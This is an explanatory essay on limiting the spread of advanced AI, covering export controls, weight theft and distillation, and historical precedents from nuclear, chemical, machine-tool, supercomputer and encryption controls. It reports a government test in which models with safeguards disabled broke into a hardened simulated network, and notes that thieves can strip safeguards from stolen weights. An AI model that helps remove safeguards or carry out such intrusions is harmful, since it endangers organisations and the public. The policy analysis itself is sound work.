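# Controlling the Spread of Advanced AI: How Non-Proliferation Controls Work and What Lax Engineering and Policy Let Through

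## What can spread, by which routes, and who tries to stop it

The term "non-proliferation" comes from nuclear policy. Applied to artificial intelligence, it means limiting how many actors hold a dangerous capability, rather than regulating how they use it. The most capable AI models are dual-use, meaning the same model that repairs a company's software can help someone break into it. Some governments, companies and researchers want to restrict the dangerous capabilities to a few vetted parties. Others think this is futile or does more harm than it prevents.

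A few organisations do much of the practical work of controlling the spread of advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. Chip makers and data-centre operators that rent out computing power choose their customers within those rules. AI developers guard their own models and decide who gets access.

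### Expensive to make, cheap to copy

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. To make one, a developer first collects and filters an enormous amount of text, code and images. The developer then pre-trains the model, which is a network of simple connected units. A training program runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers, together called the model's weights. Further training on worked examples and rewards turns the pre-trained model into something people can use.

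According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of what follows concerns two of the ingredients, compute (computing power and the chips that supply it) and weights. The training method also matters, but it is harder to pin down because much of it is in code and researchers' heads.

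Once a model's weights exist, anyone who copies them has the model without the expense of training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says the best openly published models are about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. It adds that training may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a few can run the finished model. Those few chips run one copy, and serving millions of customers takes far more. A developer also cannot easily take a model back, because training scatters copies across many machines and nobody yet has a reliable way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

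### What a copy could do in 2026

Cyber operations are the clearest current example of what is at stake. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that evaluates frontier models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without a login and had to recover the scrambled password of an administrator on the network's research systems. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

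The test was easier than a real attack in several respects. No human defenders were watching, the testers had turned off one of Windows's built-in protections, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

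AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the products that OpenAI sells to the public. Testing without safeguards is still the relevant condition for non-proliferation, because anyone who steals the weights or downloads a published model can try to remove them. Haigh expects openly available models to reach comparable cyber ability during 2027, but attackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

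### The routes

An actor without such a capability can get it in seven ways.

- It can buy AI chips openly, from the maker or a reseller, and train a model of its own.
- It can have chips smuggled in, usually through a buyer in a permitted country who passes them on (officials call this diversion).
- It can rent time on chips in somebody else's data centre, possibly in a third country, and never own any hardware.
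- It can steal the weights or the training methods, by hacking or with the help of an insider.
- It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one.
- It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run.
- It can rediscover the capability independently, as methods improve and the necessary computing power falls.

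The last route sets a limit on all the others. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. At the low estimate, an equally capable model would take about 33,000 chips next year and 11,000 the year after. At the high estimate, it would take fewer than 2,000 within a year. This range is wide enough to support quite different policies, but even at the low estimate, a limit on chips weakens over time unless someone keeps tightening it.

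Distillation is a faster route. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. But the technique needs a stronger model to copy from, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself.

The routes also substitute for one another. A perfect barrier against chip smuggling would do little about a published model that runs on hardware already in the country. But a stolen model is of limited use to a state that wants to run millions of copies and has too few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that, under most plausible regimes, a group secretly trying to automate AI research, an especially worrying use, would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Blocking either one would then be enough to stop it.

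### Two aims that need different controls

People who favour non-proliferation want at least two things from it, and often conflate them. They want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, and to slow down a rival state, which in American policy nearly always means China. When BIS issued new chip rules in November 2026, John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), invoked both aims within a few lines. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he praised the rule for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

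A criminal group cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Its realistic options are to download a model, steal one from a careless holder, or misuse an account with a commercial service. Controls against such groups therefore need to stop only moderately skilled opponents, but they must work almost every time, because a single public leak would make a dangerous model permanently available to all of them.

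Export rules cannot entirely keep advanced AI from a large state with money, engineers, an intelligence service and, in China's case, a chip industry. They can still limit how many chips the state gets and delay its progress, even if some chips leak through. If smugglers bring in a tenth of the chips the state would otherwise have bought, it still lacks the other nine tenths. Controls on model weights can't tolerate leakage in the same way, because one successful theft gives the thief the whole model, and the thief may be among the best-equipped spies in the world.

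This difference shapes the field's best-known proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It relies on deterrence to restrain the intentions of rival superpowers and on non-proliferation to limit the capabilities of "rogue actors", whose behaviour is harder to predict. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time headed the data company Scale AI.) They call security that could withstand a superpower implausible, and argue that it could take years of extreme effort and would drive out foreign staff on whom American companies depend. By their account, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most US AI companies. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, and they worry more about the public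 release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction than about theft by a rival government.

Many in Washington also want to hold back the rival. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorted American opinion into three camps in December 2024 after dozens of interviews. Advocates of control would limit the best chips and models to a small circle of allies, because they think enormous breakthroughs may be close and even a short delay for competitors is valuable. Advocates of diffusion would sell widely. They expect restrictions to make American firms lose their markets and to push other countries into building their own supply, and they cite US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow. A middle camp would use access to American technology as leverage in negotiations.

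Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly AI will become decisive, since a lead of a year or two matters far less if the transformation takes decades. The pace of cyber progress in 2026 supports those who expected a fast transformation, but it doesn't show that controls work. The diffusion camp's better arguments are about whether controls work, and they mainly concern trade between states. They have less force against denying a hacking tool to criminals, except where the camp defends open-weight release, because anyone can get a published model.

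### Three levers and their precedents

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three levers, each with a model in the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from illegitimate users. Its precedent is the control of physical inputs to weapons: enriched uranium and plutonium, the precursors of chemical weapons, and dangerous biological agents. Governments license exports of these materials and share warnings about suspicious orders, and the paper calls for similar record-keeping for chips. Unlike uranium, chips can be designed to report their location or shut down after tampering. But a bomb always needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The paper responds that compute remains the dominant influence on performance, citing a correlation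 of over 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests. That correlation is good evidence of who leads the frontier, but weaker evidence of who can reach last year's frontier, which may be all a criminal needs.

Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them. It is modeled on the secrecy around weapon designs and recipes for biological weapons, and on the vetting and monitoring of people who know them. Under the severe "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, information on nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists. AI research has a much more open culture, and a good deal of the relevant knowledge is already published.

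The third lever, AI security, consists of safeguards on the models themselves. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want sensitive functions. The authors' main precedent is DNA synthesis, where companies screen orders for known pathogens before shipping. They also point to chemical plants that automatically neutralise a hazardous substance when someone tries to extract it without authorisation. Current safeguards help but are incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's own tests of attempts to trick it into cyber assistance, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

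Other lists include mostly the same measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds two that still need research: models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be hard to use, and models that resist retraining for dangerous purposes.

### How an export control works

Export control is the main legal instrument behind the first lever. In the United States, BIS classifies goods, software and technology by their technical characteristics, chiefly processing power in the case of AI chips. BIS explains that whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the end user (the final recipient) and the end use. The exporter must work this out before shipping and, if a licence is needed, apply to BIS, which can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The system therefore depends heavily on what sellers know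 about their customers and how hard they try to find out.

The Entity List, the best-known blacklist, names foreign companies, organisations and individuals subject to special licence requirements, even where the same goods could go freely to their neighbours. Under the regulation that BIS publishes, the list can include parties that pose "a significant risk" of becoming involved in activities of concern, so the government need not wait for a proven offence. A front company with a new name and hidden owners can still evade the list until somebody identifies it.

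American controls also apply outside the United States. Mondaq's *Overview & Structure of U.S. Export Controls* explains that they cover US goods that a foreign buyer resells and some foreign goods made with US inputs. Under the foreign direct product rule, which covers the foreign goods, a chip made in Taiwan with American software and machinery may need a US licence to go to a Chinese buyer, even if it never enters the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, which BIS's *About Learn & Support* calls a "deemed export".

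Renting out computing power fitted badly into this scheme because nothing crosses a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts earlier BIS advice that providers of computing capacity fall outside the regulations because they ship the customer no goods, software or technology. Since 19 November 2026, a rule has required licences for chips in data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same rule removed the export classification for the weights of advanced models. That classification came from a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Protecting those weights now depends mostly on the developers' own security.

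## What earlier controls on physical goods achieved: nuclear material, chemicals, machine tools and supercomputers

The licensing system that BIS applies to AI chips descends from older efforts to stop dangerous goods from spreading. Controls on nuclear material have the best record. Controls on supercomputers, which the chip rules resemble most closely, have the worst. Controls on chemicals and machine tools fall in between.

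### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) divides its members into two groups. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. All other members promise never to make or acquire any, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an inspection body linked to the United Nations, check that they keep the promise. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that have it, and the nuclear powers agree to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

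The treaty took effect on 5 March 1970, according to the IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970). About 190 states have joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. China did not join until 1992. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, brings up that delay when the host proposes a similar bargain for AI.

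The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on exported nuclear equipment but doesn't list the equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of supplier states, began drawing up a "trigger list" in 1971. Exporters of listed items must ensure that the IAEA safeguards the nuclear material those items will process. In 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which added conditions on physical protection, resale and the sale of enrichment plants. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each government enforces them through its own licensing office. The group agreed on a list of dual-use goods only in 1992, after Pakistan and Iraq had already bought much of their equipment.

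### How inspectors account for uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspections are based on a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be ruled out. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

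The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These times determine how quickly inspectors need to notice a theft, and so how often they visit.

The checking itself is bookkeeping backed by measurement. A state declares what material it has and how each facility works. The operator records everything that enters and leaves. At intervals the operator measures the stock, and inspectors compare it with the books:

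material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the operator can find only 517 kg, inspectors have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 3 kg. They count and weigh items themselves and send samples to a laboratory. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA's list of tricks to watch for includes dummy fuel assemblies, false shipping records and material borrowed from another site for the day of the inspection.

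This works well for solid fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for material that flows through pipes as a liquid or powder. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Some critics think the unit is too large, and in an analysis published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, they argue for cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures by a factor of about eight. If they are right, a state could take enough for a bomb while staying well under the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

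The IAEA makes no claim to absolute assurance. It wants the risk of early detection to be high enough to put governments off.

### Nine nuclear states, and who deserves the credit

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. The physicist Zia Mian counted nine in his foreword to Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007), a study of the nuclear black market, and the usual count is still nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

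The comparison with Kennedy's number overstates what the controls achieved. Many countries that could have built a bomb in the 1960s had no strong wish for one, and American allies such as West Germany and Japan already had protection. In 2014 the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp argued that a moderately industrialised country can build basic centrifuges largely by itself, so export controls cannot explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. He thought the explanation was political.

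Others credit the controls with more. The political scientist Nicholas Miller, also in 2014, pointed out that studies of sanctions tend to look at countries that pursued nuclear weapons anyway. The threat of losing American trade and aid works best on governments that never start a weapons program, and those cases leave little evidence. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that joining the NPT makes a state less likely to seek the bomb, even after accounting for the greater willingness of states without nuclear ambitions to join.

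In the 1970s, South Korea and Pakistan each ordered a plant from France for extracting plutonium. American pressure ended the South Korean deal in 1976 and the Pakistani one in 1978. South Korea, which depended on American troops for its defence, largely gave up trying to build a bomb. Pakistan, which had fought India in 1971 and watched it test a bomb in 1974, turned to enriching uranium instead. Denying supply was enough when the buyer had a lot to lose and another source of security. Pakistan had less to lose and less outside protection, and one of its scientists, A. Q. Khan, had access to the best enrichment technology in Europe.

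### The Khan case

#### Access

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 at FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor of Urenco. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had created Urenco to enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, tubes that spin so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outward from the uranium-235. The United States had worried about the technology early, and its understanding with the three countries to keep it secret had been in effect since 1960, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents.

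Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* describes Khan's security check as a questionnaire, on which he wrote that he planned to become Dutch and gave his South African wife's nationality as Dutch. A British government file, summarised in Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), contains two accounts of his clearance. In one, Khan was cleared only for "restricted" documents, but his employer gave him secret ones through a misunderstanding. In the other, the Dutch cleared him for secret work without asking the three countries' joint commission, which had to approve any outsider, and a security officer had to retire over it.

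Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge. He took documents home, where his wife helped translate them, and colleagues saw him in the production area with a notepad. According to Nonproarchive, the problem went beyond Dutch sloppiness. Officials assumed that anyone with a security clearance could be shown technology relevant to proliferation, although the vetting for a clearance had a different purpose.

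#### The warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, found Khan's interest in the centrifuges suspicious. According to the Dutch Interior Ministry's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into how the state had treated Veerman, he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously twice in 1975 and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. He noticed no action in response. The security service became suspicious of Khan that October, partly because of his behaviour at a nuclear trade fair in Basel, and FDO moved him off centrifuge work. Khan left for Pakistan around the end of the year and did not return to his job.

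Veerman gave a full account to the parent company's management in September 1976, with an officer of the Dutch security service in the room. In 1977 he showed FDO's directors a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret items. According to the security service's notes, Veerman said that one director wanted the letter and told him it would be better to burn it. In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, citing a lack of work. The national ombudsman decided in 1986 that the dismissal was not directly connected with what he had told the security service, but the Dutch whistleblowers' authority later found it plausible that the dismissal was linked to his warnings. The security service did not interview him at length until July 1979.

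Negligence may be only part of the explanation. Slijper reports that Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said the Americans twice told the Dutch not to arrest Khan. Pakistan was a useful ally, especially after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

Britain and West Germany had a direct interest in this and learned of it late. The MP Tam Dalyell asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*). The Dutch parliament was not told everything either. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch archive on nuclear power, the public version of the government's report omitted a secret finding that Khan had obtained parts of the 4-M, a very advanced centrifuge design.

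In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for two letters asking a former colleague for centrifuge details. An appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality, according to Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade. No Dutch conviction stands against him for taking the designs. Khan denied at the time that he had passed on the documents he took home, but Nonproarchive concludes that he did pass secret information to Pakistan.

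#### The purchases

Pakistan needed hardware as well as drawings. According to Time, a Dutch official said that Khan had compiled a list of the enrichment plant's suppliers from the papers he translated. With that list, Pakistan would have known whom to approach.

*The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that in 1976 the Dutch firm Van Doorne Transmissie supplied 6,200 hard steel tubes to Pakistan without an export licence. A ministry spokesman said the firm had carried on despite spoken and written warnings. The firm's manager said it had acted openly, that anyone could order such tubes, and that it had realised it needed a licence only when customs returned about 300 of them in 1979. A ministry official admitted to the embassy that steel tubing generally needed no licence. The government expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for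 a licence themselves. Customs admitted negligence and received a reprimand.

Centrifuges also need inverters, which supply their motors with high-frequency current. Officials knew as early as 1975 that Pakistan had approached a firm called Emerson to buy some. According to a British letter in Nonproarchive's *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), Dutch and British representatives discussed it on the sidelines of a Urenco security meeting that October, and nobody proposed further action. Britain made a formal diplomatic approach about inverters three years later.

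Khan also had help from Henk Slebos, a Dutch engineer and friend from his student days, who told a court that he had regularly supplied Khan's project since 1977. Slijper notes that Slebos received only a fine for illegal exports in the 1980s. He kept trading with Pakistan, and in 2005 a court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended. Slebos claimed that much of what he sold was legal, which is quite believable given what the ministry official said about steel tubes.

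#### The sales network

By the 1990s Khan was selling nuclear technology. His buyers included Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that the plant would have required about a million parts. Khan's network had many of these parts machined at a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. In 2004 Khan confessed to the sales on Pakistani television, and President Musharraf pardoned him.

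Western intelligence services found out, and in October 2003 Italian authorities took five containers off a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the port of Taranto. The searchers missed another container of advanced centrifuge parts on the same ship, IAEA officials told the Arms Control Association. Libya gave up its programme two months after the seizure. It had also received documents on weapon design, and the IAEA later found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form. Asharq Al-Awsat's report on that finding lists 13 countries where the network had operated, several of them members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

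The lapses in the Netherlands therefore affected four weapons programmes over almost thirty years. How much time they saved Pakistan is uncertain, because Kemp's argument suggests it might have built a cruder centrifuge without Khan. Buying the technology also didn't guarantee a weapon, since Libya bought nearly everything, including a bomb design, and never got an enrichment plant running.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

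Iraq had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment effort, some of it at the site the IAEA had been visiting. The Iraqis had used electromagnetic separation, a method from the American wartime bomb project that most exporters considered obsolete and hardly monitored.

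In practice, the inspectors' job had been to verify what Iraq declared, and they had done it. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more of its industry, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material, and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs, which can detect enrichment because it leaves microscopic traces that are very hard to clean up. The agency also began evaluating each state as a whole, identifying the paths by which it could get a significant quantity and looking for signs of each.

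States can refuse the protocol, and several of the most worrying have done so or stopped applying it. But the IAEA is far more likely to find a secret plant in a state that applies it.

### Chemicals with ordinary uses

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, made largely from chemicals it had bought legally from Western companies. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used in ballpoint pen ink and can be turned into mustard gas in a single step. After UN investigators confirmed the attacks in 1984, several governments introduced export licences, but their lists differed, so buyers could go to a country that had left a chemical off its list. Australia proposed harmonising the lists, and in June 1985 fifteen countries met in Brussels for the first meeting of what became the Australia Group.

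The group has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members, now more than 40, agree on a common list of precursors and equipment, and they tell one another when they refuse a sale so that a rejected buyer can't simply go to another member. This arrangement costs little and makes purchases slower and more conspicuous. The group formed too late to stop Iraq from acquiring chemical weapons. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, shipped Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol during the 1980s, and a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005.

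Export licences also did not stop Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, because it bought its ingredients within Japan through front companies. For such groups, domestic sales matter as much as exports.

### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called CoCom. The embargo covered machine tools that can cut complex curved surfaces by moving along several axes at once. Shipyards can use these tools to make quieter submarine propellers.

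In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large nine-axis milling machines. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that controlled them. Both firms got export licences from their governments by describing the equipment as a simpler two-axis type that CoCom allowed. Licensing officials relied on the paperwork, and nobody inspected the machines.

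An employee of the trading company that handled the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985. The Japanese ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, the company denied everything, and the ministry accepted the denial. The case was reopened in 1987 only because of American pressure. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees the following year, but the fine was small and the prison sentences were suspended. The political consequences were much heavier. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the United States for three years, and Japan lengthened prison terms for illegal exports and hired more licensing staff.

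American officials said that the machines had made the US Navy much less able to hear Soviet submarines coming. That claim is hard to verify, because Soviet submarines had started to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Norwegian police later reported that firms in other CoCom countries had made similar sales. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, though perhaps by less than Congress believed. The handling of the tip is more instructive, because an insider had warned the authorities, as Veerman did in the Khan case, and the Japanese ministry accepted the suspected firm's denial until 1987.

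### Supercomputers

The United States also controlled exports of powerful computers, which help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. It measured their performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a threshold, much as BIS does with AI chips today. From 1996, civilian buyers in about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government raised the limit to 12,300 in 1999, 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002.

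That 27-fold increase in six years happened because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Apple advertised in 1999 that its new desktop computer counted as a weapon under the rule. Buyers could also connect many permitted processors to get the performance of a forbidden machine.

Compliance was poor too. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to supplying computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and paid $8.5 million. But even perfect compliance would not have kept the policy working for long. *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, had argued that a threshold makes sense only if some important military task needs more computing power than the buyer can get without a licence. Once unlicensed computers can handle every such task, licensing burdens exporters without holding back the buyer's military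 work. Weapon designers had managed with far weaker machines in earlier decades, so for many purposes unlicensed computers were already powerful enough.

### How AI chips compare

Nuclear controls had three physical advantages: a scarce input, few suppliers of the most sensitive equipment, and sites that inspectors or satellites could find. Some of these advantages apply to AI chips much more than others.

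Bomb-grade material is scarce and has hardly any ordinary customers, whereas companies sell millions of AI chips for legitimate business. The amount of compute needed to reach a given AI capability also falls over time, by a factor of three each year at the low end of Barnett's estimates. If plutonium behaved the same way, today's significant quantity of 8 kg would be 2.7 kg next year and 0.9 kg the year after, and an accounting system built around a fixed amount would soon be useless. Chips are easier to count than plutonium in solution because they are separate objects, but an inspector would first need to know how many there were supposed to be.

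The small number of suppliers is what most favors controls on AI chips, and in this respect chips are arguably easier to control than centrifuges ever were. Mian thought that perhaps a thousand companies had profited from Khan's trade. McGuire counts five companies that make the vast majority of the world's advanced chip-making equipment, all in the United States, Japan or the Netherlands, including ASML, which supplies the essential lithography machines. McGuire estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, will produce at most 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

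In the 1990s only a few American and Japanese firms built the best supercomputers, but that didn't make controls effective, because buyers could use mass-market processors instead. So far the gap between American and Chinese AI chips seems to be widening. McGuire estimates that Huawei's best chip has about a fifth of the performance of Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans that will fall to a seventeenth in two years. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that a data centre can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as buyers of ordinary processors did in the 1990s. McGuire replies that China cannot make enough even of the weaker chips. He helped to design the American controls and has an interest in their success, but others can check his claim about manufacturing capacity.

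A site that trains a model on 100,000 chips is about as hard to hide as a reactor, because it needs well over 100 megawatts of electricity and the cooling plant and power lines to match. Running a finished model is easier to hide, as a small centrifuge plant is. More than sixty years ago, an American industry study concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build, according to the National Security Archive (2012), and Pakistan, Iran and Libya all tried to build them. A handful of chips running a copied model would fit in an office server room, and the electricity bill would not stand out from those of other tenants.

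## What earlier controls on information achieved: cryptography, hacking tools and gene synthesis

Model weights spread by copying, like other information, so past controls on information are a closer precedent than controls on uranium or milling machines. Three especially useful examples are the American restrictions on encryption software, the secrecy around a government hacking tool, and the checks companies make before manufacturing DNA to order.

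### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many values an eavesdropper would have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that total, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. A 128-bit key has too many for anyone to search them all.

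Until 1983, every American export of encryption needed its own licence from the State Department, which classed encryption as a munition. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and to see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to read foreign communications, so they were trying to gain time.

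Under the munitions label, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on an export application. It could refuse one on very general grounds, even if a foreign company already sold an equivalent product, and no court could review the decision. For ordinary dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, needed specific grounds for a refusal, and had to consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent.

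In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to treat mass-market programs as dual-use goods if their keys had no more than 40 bits. A separate limit of 512 bits applied to the numbers that two computers use to agree on a key. Those numbers have to be longer because there are much faster ways to attack them than trying every value. Products within these limits, which became known as "export-grade", were weak even by the standards of the time. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations.

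### PGP and the Bernstein case

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which gave ordinary computer users encryption far stronger than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and it was soon in use abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated for three years. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program online himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). The prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason, though a conviction would not have recalled the copies already in circulation. Seiger (1996), in *Victory for Zimmermann, Fundamental Privacy Issues Remain*, pointed out that dropping the case left open whether posting a program online could break the export rules.

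Officials also ruled in 1994 that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could leave the country freely, but that a diskette with the same programs was a defence article. In 1997 PGP's supporters took advantage of this by sending printed books of its source code to Europe, where volunteers scanned more than 6,000 pages and turned them back into working software.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the academic paper, the source code and even a set of instructions in English, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. Bernstein had noticed that the government controlled encryption but not hash functions, which reduce a piece of data to a short fingerprint.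 Snuffle showed how to turn any freely available hash function into an encryption system, and its source code filled less than four printed pages.

He sued in February 1995, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a "prior restraint" on speech, which American courts very rarely allow. The procedure made the restraint worse, because officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and could avoid the 90-day deadline by referring an application to the President. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can directly control a machine. Fletcher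 replied that people write source code for other people to read, and that a computer can't use it until another program has translated it into object code.

The ruling never became a lasting precedent. In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*). By then the government was already rewriting the rules. A lower court dismissed the suit in 2003, after a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of the new rules (Bernstein, 2003, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*). Other federal courts had upheld the controls, looking mainly at what encryption software does rather than what it expresses.

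Even if the 1999 ruling had survived, it would give limited protection to someone who publishes model weights. Fletcher expressly left object code undecided, and weights are more like object code than source code, because a machine runs them and hardly anyone can read them. She also noted that courts may allow a prior restraint where publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. The government had not claimed that Snuffle would cause such damage, but it might make that claim about a model that could help build a biological weapon. Her objections to a licensing scheme without deadlines or judicial review would still apply.

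### Four years of retreat

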